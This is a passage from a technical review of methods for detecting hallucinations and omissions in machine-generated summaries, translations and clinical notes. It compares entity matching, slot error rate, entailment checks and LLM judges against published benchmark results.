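In the clinic example, the ECG has the status "to be booked" in the source and "done" in the note. Because the names match but the statuses differ, the checker reports an alteration, which brings the total to all five mistakes. "Fever, absent" would also no longer match "fever, present", and linking each drug to its dose would reveal the swapped prescriptions.

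Each attribute must also be extracted, and extraction can fail. *HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) measured what relations add when checking answers to legal questions. A small LLM lists the relations in each text as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (tenant, must pay, rent). One score is the share of the answer's entities that appear in the source or the question. A second score is the share of the answer's relations that match a relation there, with the same two entities and a compatible label. An answer in which the landlord pays the tenant should pass the entity check but fail the relation check.

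The test used 1,100 question-and-answer pairs about leases and court opinions. The hallucinated answers had entities replaced (for example, "Westfield Properties LLC" became "Parkview Realty Inc.") or logical contradictions inserted. The entity score alone had an AUROC of 0.87, the relation score alone 0.65, and the two together 0.89.

So relations added very little in this test, partly because the test favours entity checks, which are well suited to finding replaced company names. The extracted relations also seem noisy, judging by the 0.65, probably because the LLM can express the same relation differently in the two texts. Noël and colleagues don't report separate results for negations or for planned actions recorded as done, so we don't know how much relations help with those errors.

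They also overstate their result when they call an answer "provably grounded" if all its entities and relations are in the source's graph. Their proof shows only that such an answer gets perfect scores, and a text can still be wrong if the extractor drops a "not" when building the graph.

*Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (Landes, Herur and colleagues, 2026) uses much richer graphs. It converts each text into a graph of its concepts, their attributes and who does what to whom, then links similar parts of the two graphs. A neural network trained on labelled examples then judges whether the source supports the response. On four datasets, it outperformed GPT-4o and the other methods it was compared with. However, two of the datasets have only 104 and 124 examples, and only 15% of those were used for testing, which leaves fewer than 20 test answers in each.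 The network also judges the response as a whole, so a reviewer still has to find the passage that is wrong.

### How accurate are entity checks?

Legal answers with replaced names are a much easier test than the patient summaries in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024). LLMs wrote these summaries from doctors' accounts of hospital stays, and two senior medical students marked 114 hallucinations in 100 of them. A detector built on MedCat then flagged every medical concept that was in a summary but not in the doctor's account.

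The detector had 20.3% recall and 3.4% precision. That works out to about seven flags per summary, nearly all false alarms. Matching synonyms with SapBERT raised precision only to 3.9%. GPT-4, given instructions describing the kinds of error, reached 13.0% precision and 21.5% recall.

The task explains much of this, because the summaries replace medical language with everyday language, and a correct statement may share no terms with its source. Many of the errors also weren't medical concepts. Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications made up only 41 of the 114 hallucinations. The largest group, with 44, was unsupported words, which can be as small as a "mild" in front of "pneumonia". Comparing two texts in the same clinical language should do better than 3.4%, but these results are a good reason to measure how well it works before relying on it.

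*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of the same weakness. The paper used MedCat's flags to help create training examples for a small LLM. After training, hallucinations in the LLM's summaries fell from 29 to 15, but the number that contradicted the record stayed at eight. This would be expected if MedCat rarely flags contradictions, which often reuse the source's own entities. However, the counts are small, and revising the summaries without any detector cut contradictions to two, so MedCat's flags aren't the only influence on these numbers.

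Short texts are another problem. On TruthfulQA, where the texts averaged 85 words and about six entities, Noël and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.42, which is worse than chance. In more than 70% of cases, the extractor found almost nothing to compare. For the same reason, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2024) decided against entity methods for texts of one or two sentences in *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024*. The AUROC also dropped from 0.94 for ordinary lease contracts to 0.85 for contracts with convoluted clauses, where the extractor missed more entities.

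All of these tests look for hallucinations. The main difficulty in detecting omissions is the number of source entities that don't appear in the summary. In the hospital records that Adams and colleagues studied, the notes from one stay mentioned 473 distinct concepts on average, and only 5.7% of concepts appeared in the clinician's summary. A simple comparison would therefore flag about 446 concepts as omissions, even in a clinician's summary.

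A long list of unmatched entities can still be useful to a program. Hossain and colleagues extract concepts from a visit transcript, group mentions of the same concept, and list those missing from the draft note. An LLM then adds the missing concepts to the note, using the transcript lines that mention them. This raised concept recall by up to 5.59 points and atomic-fact recall by up to 7.08 points. The first gain is somewhat circular, because the LLM was told to name each missing concept and the score counts named concepts. The second is better evidence that the list contains real omissions, but it doesn't show what share of the list they make up. The method also discards relations between concepts, so "ECG done" in the draft would count as covering an ECG that the clinic still has to book.

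### Using entities to guide the writing

Researchers also use entity comparison to filter training data so that models generate better text. Nan and colleagues found that in XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, only 79% of the entities in the human-written summaries appeared in the articles, so a model trained on them learned to add names. When the researchers removed the examples with unmatched entities, the trained model's entity precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2%.

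*Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) kept such examples but labelled them. It put a code before each training article to indicate how much of the summary's entity content came from the article. A user can then ask for the most faithful kind of summary by giving the trained model the corresponding code.

SPEER also addresses omissions. A small model first predicts which concepts in the hospital notes belong in the summary. The LLM then receives the notes with those concepts marked, and before writing each sentence it lists the ones it will use. For one of the two LLMs tested, this raised the share of important concepts covered from 33.9% to 43.0%, averaged over three datasets. The share of entities with no match in the source fell from 12.6% to 7.8%.

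A simpler version, which only listed the concepts in the prompt, shows that entity recall is a risky target because a summary can mention more of the right entities and still be less accurate. Coverage rose to 40.1%, but the share of unmatched entities also rose, to 15.1%, and a separate measure of faithfulness got worse. Adams and colleagues suspect that the LLM relied more on the list and less on how the notes used each term.

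### Where the method is still worth using

Speed is one reason to keep the entity check. *SummaC* (2021) compared detectors on news summaries, using the same hardware for each. A basic entity check processed 55,900 documents a minute, about 130 times as many as the best method, which used an entailment model. But it was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 74.4% for the best method. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so chance is 50%.) Hardware and models have changed since then, but looking up names still takes much less compute than running a language model on every statement. That advantage shrinks if an LLM has to extract the entities and relations, as in HalluGraph.

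The other reason is that anyone can check a flag. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that "20 mg" doesn't appear in the source, whereas an overall score of 0.7 for a note doesn't identify which details to check. If the extractor is deterministic, the same texts and rules also always produce the same flags.

Exact comparison also flags small differences that people let pass. *Advacheck at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy, 2025) describes a system for checking answers to factual questions. The system flagged "Albero Foulois" in an answer about Alberto Fouillioux. The human annotators hadn't marked that name as an error, and such cases lowered the system's score. But most people would want to know about a misspelled name in a patient's record or a legal citation.

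Comparing entities in both directions works best for short lists of things that all have to be right, such as the drugs, doses and allergies in a clinical note or the parties, dates and sums in a contract. In these lists, an entity found in only one text usually matters, and names vary less than they do in ordinary conversation. Even then, a clean result means only that the names and numbers match. A note can pass and still list a drug as current when the patient has stopped taking it.

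## How is the check done when nothing may be left out?

A restaurant description written from a database record usually has to include every field, and a translation has to convey the whole original. The importance of each detail therefore hardly matters, and a checker can run much the same test from source to output to find omissions and from output to source to find hallucinations. Most of the methods in this section date from 2015 to 2023 and use models that are small by today's standards, but later checks for summaries borrow from them.

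### Slot error rate

In data-to-text generation, each field of the record is a slot with a value. The slot error rate (SER) is the number of mistakes per slot. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define it as:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong values}}{\text{slots in the record}}$$

An earlier version, in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015), counted only missing and redundant slots.

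Suppose the record for a fictional restaurant, Harbour Cup, has four slots: café, Italian food, cheap and riverside area. A system writes "Harbour Cup is a cheap, family-friendly Italian café." It omits the area and adds "family-friendly", with no wrong values, so the SER is (1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 50%. If the system had instead put the café in the city centre, SER would count one wrong value, whereas a two-way lookup would report an omission and a hallucination.

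Software has to recognise the slots in running text before it can count them. Dušek and colleagues wrote patterns to match the ways people express each value. The patterns made only two mistakes in 400 machine-written descriptions, which tend to repeat the same phrases, but were at least partly wrong on 39 of 200 sampled human-written ones. Patterns also cover only the slots someone thought of. If the system had invented live music instead of "family-friendly", a script with no pattern for music would miss it and report an SER of 25%.

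Dušek and colleagues also used SER to investigate why systems omit things. They studied E2E, a set of restaurant records with descriptions by crowd workers, who often left slots out or added some. A basic neural generator trained on this data omitted 15.8% of slots and added fewer than 0.1%. The researchers then corrected the training records to match the descriptions, and the retrained generator omitted 0.6%. Total SER was 2.6% when they corrected only the slots that the crowd workers had left out, compared with 13.1% when they corrected only the added ones. The generator had apparently learned to omit slots from descriptions that omitted them. An LLM learns from far more than one small dataset, so this may explain little about omissions today.

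### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner replaced the patterns with a general entailment model that they didn't train on restaurant data. The check has three steps:

1. Turn each field into a sentence with a template, so that "area: riverside" becomes "Harbour Cup is in the riverside area."
2. Take the whole output as the premise and test each of these sentences as a hypothesis. Any sentence that the output doesn't entail is an omission.
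3. Join all the record's sentences into one premise and test the whole output as the hypothesis. If the record doesn't entail it, the output contains a hallucination.

For Harbour Cup, a correct model would give these results:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Harbour Cup is a café. | Yes | Conveyed |
| Output | Harbour Cup serves Italian food. | Yes | Conveyed |
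| Output | Harbour Cup is cheap. | Yes | Conveyed |
| Output | Harbour Cup is in the riverside area. | No | Omission |
| All four record sentences | Harbour Cup is a cheap, family-friendly Italian café. | No | Hallucination |

The omission test identifies the missing field. The hallucination test shows only that something in the sentence is unsupported, so a person still has to find the phrase "family-friendly". This is the reverse of the usual situation with summaries, and it happens because only the record, not the output, comes divided into facts.

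Dušek and Kasner compared their entailment-based check with hand-written patterns on 13,230 outputs from the E2E systems. The two methods' results (correct, omission, hallucination or both) matched in 91.1% of cases. The researchers reviewed 100 disagreements by hand and found the entailment model right in 45 and the patterns right in 34, so the check's true accuracy is probably higher than 91.1%. On WebNLG, a harder dataset with more varied facts, the check matched crowd workers' ratings a little over 75% of the time.

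Some of the failures came from the templates. One record listed English as the language of the book *Aenir*, and the template turned this into "One of the languages of Aenir is English language". The model then rejected the correct output "aenir is written in english". In other cases, the model failed to match a value to a reasonable paraphrase, such as "adult only" for a restaurant that isn't family-friendly.

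A current LLM would probably accept that paraphrase, but varied wording was a serious problem for the 2020 model. Measured against expert labels, its accuracy at separating correct from faulty descriptions was 97.8% for machine-written text and 70.0% for human-written text. People wrote or spoke every word of a clinical transcript, so results on tidy database records are weak evidence of how well the check would work on one.

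### Deleting a phrase to see if anyone misses it

A translation has no list of slots, so the checker has to find its own units. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, do this with contrastive conditioning, which uses a translation model to score an existing translation instead of writing a new one. If $X$ is the source and $Y$ the translation, the score is the average log-probability of the translation's tokens (words or parts of words):

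$$\text{score}(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

The checker deletes one phrase from the source and scores the same translation again. If the score goes up, the translation fits the shortened source better, which suggests that the translation left out the deleted phrase.

For example, suppose the German version of "Take one tablet daily with food" leaves out "with food". The scores below are invented:

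| Source given to the model | Score of the German translation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily with food. | −0.60 | Starting point |
| Take one tablet daily. | −0.25 (higher) | "With food" is probably missing |
| Take one tablet with food. | −1.10 (lower) | "Daily" is probably there |

To find additions, the checker swaps the two texts, deleting phrases from the German and using a German-to-English model to score how likely the English original is. If the German had an extra "before bedtime", deleting it should make the English more likely. The phrases come from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, which lets the checker delete "with food" as a unit and skip words like "the". For English-to-German translation, the checker needed about 30 scores per sentence.

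Vamvas and Sennrich call omissions undertranslation and additions overtranslation. These terms can be confusing because Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for marking translation errors, uses them for errors that are closer to alterations. In MQM, an undertranslation is too vague, like "doctor" for "cardiologist", and an overtranslation is too specific, like "cardiologist" for "doctor".

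The method worked much better for omissions than for additions. The researchers ran it on real translations in which professionals had marked the errors:

| | Share of segments with the error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English to German | 10.0% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Omissions, Chinese to English | 17.7% | 25.8% | 62.0% |
| Additions, English to German | 3.3% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
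| Additions, Chinese to English | 1.7% | 1.7% | 40.6% |

The first column, calculated from the paper's counts, is also the precision of a detector that flags segments at random. The addition detector was little better than random flagging, and for Chinese it was no better. Additions were rare, but that alone doesn't explain a result so close to random. Vamvas and Sennrich suspect that grammatical differences between the two languages caused many of the false alarms.

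The precision for omissions is also somewhat understated, because the method sometimes found omissions that all three of the original human annotators had missed.

Other flags show that a word's importance still matters somewhat in translation. The method flagged "few" in "in the next few days" because the German had only "in the next days", but a linguist judged that the word didn't need translating.

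The paper's most useful result may be about the competing method, a model trained on artificial omissions and additions. For English to German, that model had an F1 of 0.98 for artificial additions and 0.95 for artificial omissions. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.) On real translations, its F1 fell to 0.04 for additions and 0.11 for omissions.

### HalOmi: different detectors for different errors

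Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) built *HalOmi*, a test set of real omissions and hallucinations. They used NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, to translate nine language pairs in both directions. Five pairs joined English with a widely used language such as Spanish or Chinese, and the rest involved languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Kashmiri. The model made few serious errors, so the researchers included many translations that existing detectors had scored badly. The share of errors in the set therefore does not reflect how often the model normally makes them.

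For each language in HalOmi, one professional translator marked the hallucinated and omitted words and another reviewed the marks. The dataset has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024). Each example is graded separately for hallucination and omission on a four-level scale: none, one or two words, partial, or nearly everything. In HalOmi, hallucinations include only content unrelated to the source, a narrower definition than this report's that leaves out ordinary mistranslations such as a wrong dose. In one full hallucination, a German fragment about verified documents became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying."

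The researchers then measured how often each detector ranked a worse translation above a better one, a version of AUROC for several grades. They tested omissions only on translations without hallucinations. These are some of the averages over all 18 directions:

| Detector | What it measures | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | How confident the translating model was in its own words | 0.79 | 0.56 |
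| ALTI | How much the output's words drew on the source | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTIᵀ | How much each source word contributed to the output | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| LaBSE | How similar the two sentences are in meaning | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| XNLI | Whether each sentence entails the other | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The model's confidence was a good guide to hallucinations but nearly worthless for detecting omissions. This makes sense because a model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still skip a clause. ALTI and ALTIᵀ trace the same contributions between words, but ALTI averages them over the output and is better at detecting hallucinations, while ALTIᵀ averages them over the source and is better at detecting omissions.

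Results differed greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. XNLI did well on the widely used languages but fell to around chance on the others, where detectors that used the translation model's internals did better. Customers of a commercial LLM rarely have access to those internals.

Dale and colleagues also produced artificial errors by weakening the model's connection to the source, and the ranking of detectors changed. ALTI became the best at finding hallucinations, while ALTIᵀ dropped from 0.77 to 0.62 on omissions, behind XNLI. This change and the collapse of the trained model in the earlier paper together give strong reason to distrust a detector tested only on planted errors.

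The grades also have a weakness, since they depend on the number of words and not on what the words mean. HalOmi counts a Spanish translation of "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public" as a partial omission because it leaves out "in a way", although no meaning is lost. Dropping the single word "not" would get a milder grade, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

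### What has changed with LLM translators

HalOmi tested one translation model that predates current LLMs, and some of that model's errors now look dated. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) contrasts the repetition and babble of older systems with the varied extra content that LLMs produce, for which it prefers the word "overgeneration". Fully invented translations still occur in languages with little data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were common in LLM translations involving Dinka and Kanuri, and that in many cases everything in the set of medical conversations was invented.

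Omissions also still occur. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that when a model translated very long documents in one go, its translations were clearly shorter than human ones. Translating in pieces reduced the gap. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, omission or truncation was the most common type of major error, accounting for 52 of 169. The audit sampled suspicious translations, and most of the omissions came from one model, Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind.

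LLMs now also do the checking. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, asked four of them to mark errors in translations that professionals had already marked. They measured agreement as F1, counting a match when two annotators marked overlapping text and gave it the same category:

| Agreement with human annotators | Omissions | Additions |
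|---|---|---|
| Another human | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the researchers turned reasoning off or down for the three open ones, so the best current judges probably do better. The human row is more troubling because professionals agreed poorly about omissions even in a task where nearly everything belongs in the output. Disagreement about importance therefore can't be the only reason omissions are hard to label.

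Some newer work leaves omissions out of the task. In *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), the detector has to return passages copied from the translation. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) shows the model the source but doesn't let it mark anything there. Neither method can mark a missing phrase, because the phrase has no words in the translation. The annotators in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoided this problem by marking additions in the translation and omissions in the source.

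*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) comes closest to a fully symmetrical check. For each word, its method looks for the closest match in meaning in the other text. A source word without a good match may have been omitted, and a translated word without one may have been added. Repeated names and punctuation create many false matches in long documents, so the method first pairs large blocks of text and then matches words only within paired blocks. On whole documents translated from English to German, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 for omissions and 0.86 for additions. For Japanese to Chinese, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77.

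Wastl and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4-mini to list the matching words in a single response. It did reasonably well on sentences in some languages, but almost all of its matches on full documents were wrong.

### Which of these lessons apply to summaries?

The warnings about confidence and artificial errors should apply to summaries too. Leaving out a penicillin allergy need not lower a model's confidence in the words it did write, and a detector that finds deleted sentences in a test may miss the omissions that models actually make. Testing source facts one at a time is still useful because each failure identifies a specific fact.

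A missing fact isn't necessarily an error in a summary, because a summary has no list of slots it must fill. Contrastive conditioning can't make up for that, since deleting source content that the summary rightly skipped could also make the summary more likely. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) adapts the likelihood test to summaries, but likelihood can show only whether the summary reflects a fact, not whether it should.

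Like Zou and colleagues' work, *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) uses a human-written reference summary to define omissions. But it checks for hallucinations against the source as well, and counts an entity as hallucinated only if it appears in neither text.

Part of a summary can still work like a database record. If a clinic requires every note to state the patient's allergies, current medicines and doses, a checker can treat each of these items as a slot.

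## How is each statement in the output checked against the source?

Even without a list of slots, a checker can test each statement in a summary or note against the source. This can catch errors that an entity comparison misses, such as "ECG done". The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the output into sentences or atomic facts.
2. For each one, find the source passages most likely to bear on it. With a short source, the checker can skip this step and use the whole text.
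3. Judge whether those passages support the statement.
4. Combine the judgements into a score for the whole text, or list the statements that failed.

In the clinic example, the checker should compare the statement that the patient has had the ECG with the source line about booking one, and find that the line doesn't support it. One way to look for omissions is to run the same tools in the other direction, checking the source's statements against the output.

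### Ways to score support

*SummaC* splits both texts into sentences and runs an entailment model on every pair. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails output sentence $j$, the support for $j$ is the highest probability that any source sentence gives it:

$$s_j = \max_i E_{ij}$$

The paper's example has four source sentences and three summary sentences. The summary sentences have support scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the third is the hallucination. Given the whole source and the whole summary at once, the same model assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment and so missed the error. Entailment models of that period were trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and performed poorly on longer texts.

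Because the method uses only the highest score, one erroneously high score can make a false sentence pass the check. A second version of SummaC therefore uses a small trained layer that combines the scores from all the source sentences.

AlignScore (2023) keeps this structure but replaces the entailment model with one trained on a large mix of text-comparison tasks, and compares each output sentence with longer chunks of the source. MiniCheck (2024) is a small model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at this task.

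Question answering can also be used to check the output, as in the well-known QAFactEval (2022). A program generates questions from the output, answers each one from the output and again from the source, and compares the answers. For the question "What dose of lisinopril does the patient take?", the answer is 20 mg in the generated clinic note and 10 mg in the source. The source contains no answer to a question about nausea.

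FActScore (2023) breaks a text into atomic claims and checks each against a knowledge source. The score is precision, the share of claims that pass. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), researchers have typically applied FActScore to narrow tasks such as biographies. *ASCRIBE* (2026) also measures precision, in Thai clinical notes, with GPT-5 as the judge. A statement passes only if the conversation supports all of it.

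An LLM can do the judging step in any of these designs, and its instructions can include rules that an entailment model cannot take as input. The judge in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), for example, compares claims with a clinician's own summary and labels each one supported, contradicted or not addressed. It treats certainty as part of the claim, so if the clinician raised pneumonia only as a possibility, "the patient has pneumonia" counts as contradicted.

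Some trained checkers explain the label they return. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes a model that also gives the evidence and the type of error, which a reviewer can use as a starting point.

### When an average hides an error

SummaC's final score is the mean of the sentence scores. The alternative is to take the lowest:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{minimum} = \min_j s_j$$

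| Text | Statement scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC's example | 0.98, 0.99, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| The same, without the third sentence | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.98 |
| An invented note with 30 statements | 29 at 0.98, one at 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

One unsupported sentence noticeably lowers the mean for a three-sentence summary but barely changes it for the longer note, even if the unsupported statement is a wrong dose.

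*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an LLM's summary of one hospital stay. Although 27 of its 30 statements (90%) passed, one of the three failures was the claim that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes record that they did it for a procedure.

The minimum also has a drawback, because one wrong rejection by the checker makes an accurate note fail. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 11% of supported statements, which is about the rate for two models described below. If its mistakes are independent, about 90% of accurate 20-statement notes would fail. A list of the failed statements is more useful than either number to a person who has to correct the note.

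The same objection applies to judges that rate a whole text at once. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect), and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. It can rank summaries quickly, but its ratings don't identify which statement is wrong, such as an incorrect dose.

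### How accurate are the checkers now?

SummaC's 2021 results are out of date. The main current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, in which people have labelled each claim as supported or not by a given document. Hobbs and Hinson list the leaderboard as of mid-November 2026, when the best published average score was about 79.5%. The top five places were held by "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text.

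A system built at the company Genstrata queries three models and combines their answers by a fixed rule. It scored 79.51%, give or take about a point, which is effectively tied with the best single model's 79.45%.

The results behind the average vary widely by dataset. The Genstrata system reached 90.6% on REVEAL but 60.0% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. All seven top systems scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA. These systems are very different, so their similar scores make me suspect the labels or the documents at least as much as the checkers.

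Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake a checker makes. Used alone, two of the three models accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. The third model was stricter. The first two models both rated 20% of the claims as supported with high confidence, and 98.7% of those claims were supported.

Paying for a stronger LLM judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had eight LLMs judge whether cited sources supported the claims citing them. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals all overlapped. The test was deliberately hard, since the sources supported only 18.4% of the claims.

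F1 can be misleading when one class dominates. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) tested several detectors on simplified scientific texts. A classifier that never saw the source reached an F1 of 0.95, but apparently about nine in ten of the test sentences counted as spurious, so a program that flagged every sentence would have scored about the same. The detectors look weaker by AUROC, which was 0.65 for that classifier, 0.53 for an entailment model and 0.68 for an LLM judge that did see the source.

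### VeriFact: checking against a patient's record

VeriFact checks an account of a hospital stay against all the patient's earlier notes. An LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, splits both the account and the notes into short statements. For each statement in the account, the system retrieves up to 50 related statements from the notes, and the same LLM labels the account's statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

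Chung and colleagues tested the method on two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a clinician and one by an LLM. Three clinicians labelled every statement, which took 1,618 hours, and the majority label was treated as correct. The final dataset has 13,070 statements (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*).

The 2025 preprint reported 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' majority label for whole sentences in the LLM-written accounts, and 88.8% for atomic facts. The best configuration in the published version reached 93.2%, for which Fox and colleagues cite an interval of 92.3% to 94.0%. HLTH (2026) compares this with the 88.5% agreement among clinicians and reports the researchers' view that automated checking can be more consistent than manual review.

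That comparison favors VeriFact because its labels were compared with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual errors, while the clinicians were compared with one another. Also, most statements in the LLM-written accounts were supported, so a checker can score well mainly by accepting supported statements.

When at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported", agreement among them was only 31% to 34%. Selecting only statements with an objection automatically lowers this figure, but it is still about what would result if one clinician objected and the other two disagreed with them. The 93.2% is therefore good evidence that VeriFact recognises supported statements, but much weaker evidence that it catches hallucinations.

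Experts also disagreed in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, which concerns cancer research papers. Agreement among those who checked individual facts was only 0.36 to 0.43 (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A panel of five LLMs matched the experts' combined verdict best, at 0.67, when a fact needed four of the five votes to pass.

VeriFact's agreement depended more on the number of facts it retrieved than on any other setting, and it was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Agreement was only about 79% on accounts written by clinicians, who knew things the notes didn't contain, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels.

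### Very long sources

*LongNovel* (2026) tests checkers on summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters, with sources from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half the summaries contain hallucinations. Some of these come from LLMs' ordinary mistakes, and others the researchers had LLMs plant. The figures below are balanced accuracy:

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
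| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on LongNovel examples | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Most checkers did worse on the longest sources, but DeepSeek-v4-flash didn't. MiniCheck, which works well on short documents, was no better than guessing even at 16,000 tokens. The set with the longest sources has only 100 summaries, so the intervals are wide (0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2-chat), and stronger models have appeared since.

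Training greatly improved the small Qwen model, but at 16,000 tokens nearly all of the gain disappeared when the training data left out the planted errors. The model may partly have learned what planted errors look like.

Searching for relevant passages doesn't always help with long sources. LongNovel also split each summary into small pieces, matched each piece with a passage of the novel, and passed the summary only if every piece passed. At 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's score from 0.68 to 0.51, while GPT-5.2-chat's rose slightly from 0.81 to 0.83. LongNovel explains that more pieces require more judgements, so a weaker judge's mistakes accumulate. Taking the minimum score has the same problem.

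Some failures were unrelated to finding the passage. Models couldn't always match a series of actions and conversations to a correct general description of them. They also flagged accurate summaries for leaving out minor details, mistaking omissions for hallucinations.

### Lost context, scattered evidence and retractions

Splitting a sentence into pieces before checking it can hide an error in how the pieces are connected. *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which President Barack Obama declares that the US will not send troops to Ukraine. The split separates the speaker, the act of declaring and the policy. If Joe Biden says this in the source, the source still supports the policy, and none of the pieces attributes the statement to Obama.

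Splitting text into claims can also create claims that aren't in the original text. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The LLM paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye that a heart ultrasound can neither detect nor rule out.

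Keeping whole sentences avoids these errors but causes others. In the clinician-written accounts, 19.8% of sentences weren't checkable statements, mostly because they were fragments or too vague, compared with 0.4% of atomic facts. Hobbs and Hinson's system checks the parts of a claim separately, but also runs two models on the whole claim and doesn't confirm it if both flag it as doubtful.

The evidence for a statement can also be split between two parts of the source. Suppose a patient says early in a visit that lisinopril causes a cough, and ten minutes later mentions having stopped it for that reason. A note that reads "stopped lisinopril because of a cough" is correct, but it may not follow from either remark alone. SummaC uses the highest score from any single source sentence, so it could wrongly flag the note as unsupported. An LLM judge can combine the two remarks if the search finds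 both.

Retractions cause the opposite error. If a doctor says "I'll give you the injection today" and later decides against it, the first remark strongly supports a note that records the injection, so a checker that stops at the best supporting passage will pass the note. Fox and colleagues found a case in which two scribes recorded a treatment as delivered although the doctor had explicitly retracted it.

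Medical records make this worse, because a corrected mistake can remain in older notes. VeriFact treats those notes as true. It can give the judge each note's date, but presenting the facts with dates worked no better than ordering them by relevance. Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of timing. If so, it may miss retractions, which only the order of the remarks reveals.

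### Does a reasonable inference count as support?

Even with the right passages, two judges can apply different standards. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the two hallucination rates mentioned earlier, which came from two LLM judges that checked notes for the same 100 consultations. The strict judge marked anything "not directly stated in the conversation" as a hallucination, which gave a rate of 35.2%. The lenient judge also accepted paraphrases, standard phrases and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, which gave a rate of 9.1%. The rate from human annotators was 10.4%.

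Part of that gap comes from factors other than inference. The strict judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it flagged lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Almost no one would defend those flags. The lenient judge could also consult a medical knowledge base and was instructed to look for evidence from every section of the note, so the two judges differed in several ways.

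The real dispute concerns statements like these, all from one consultation about stomach pain:

| In the conversation | In the note | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning pain after meals, daily ibuprofen, a test ordered for bacteria that cause ulcers | Peptic ulcer disease | Hallucinated | Supported |
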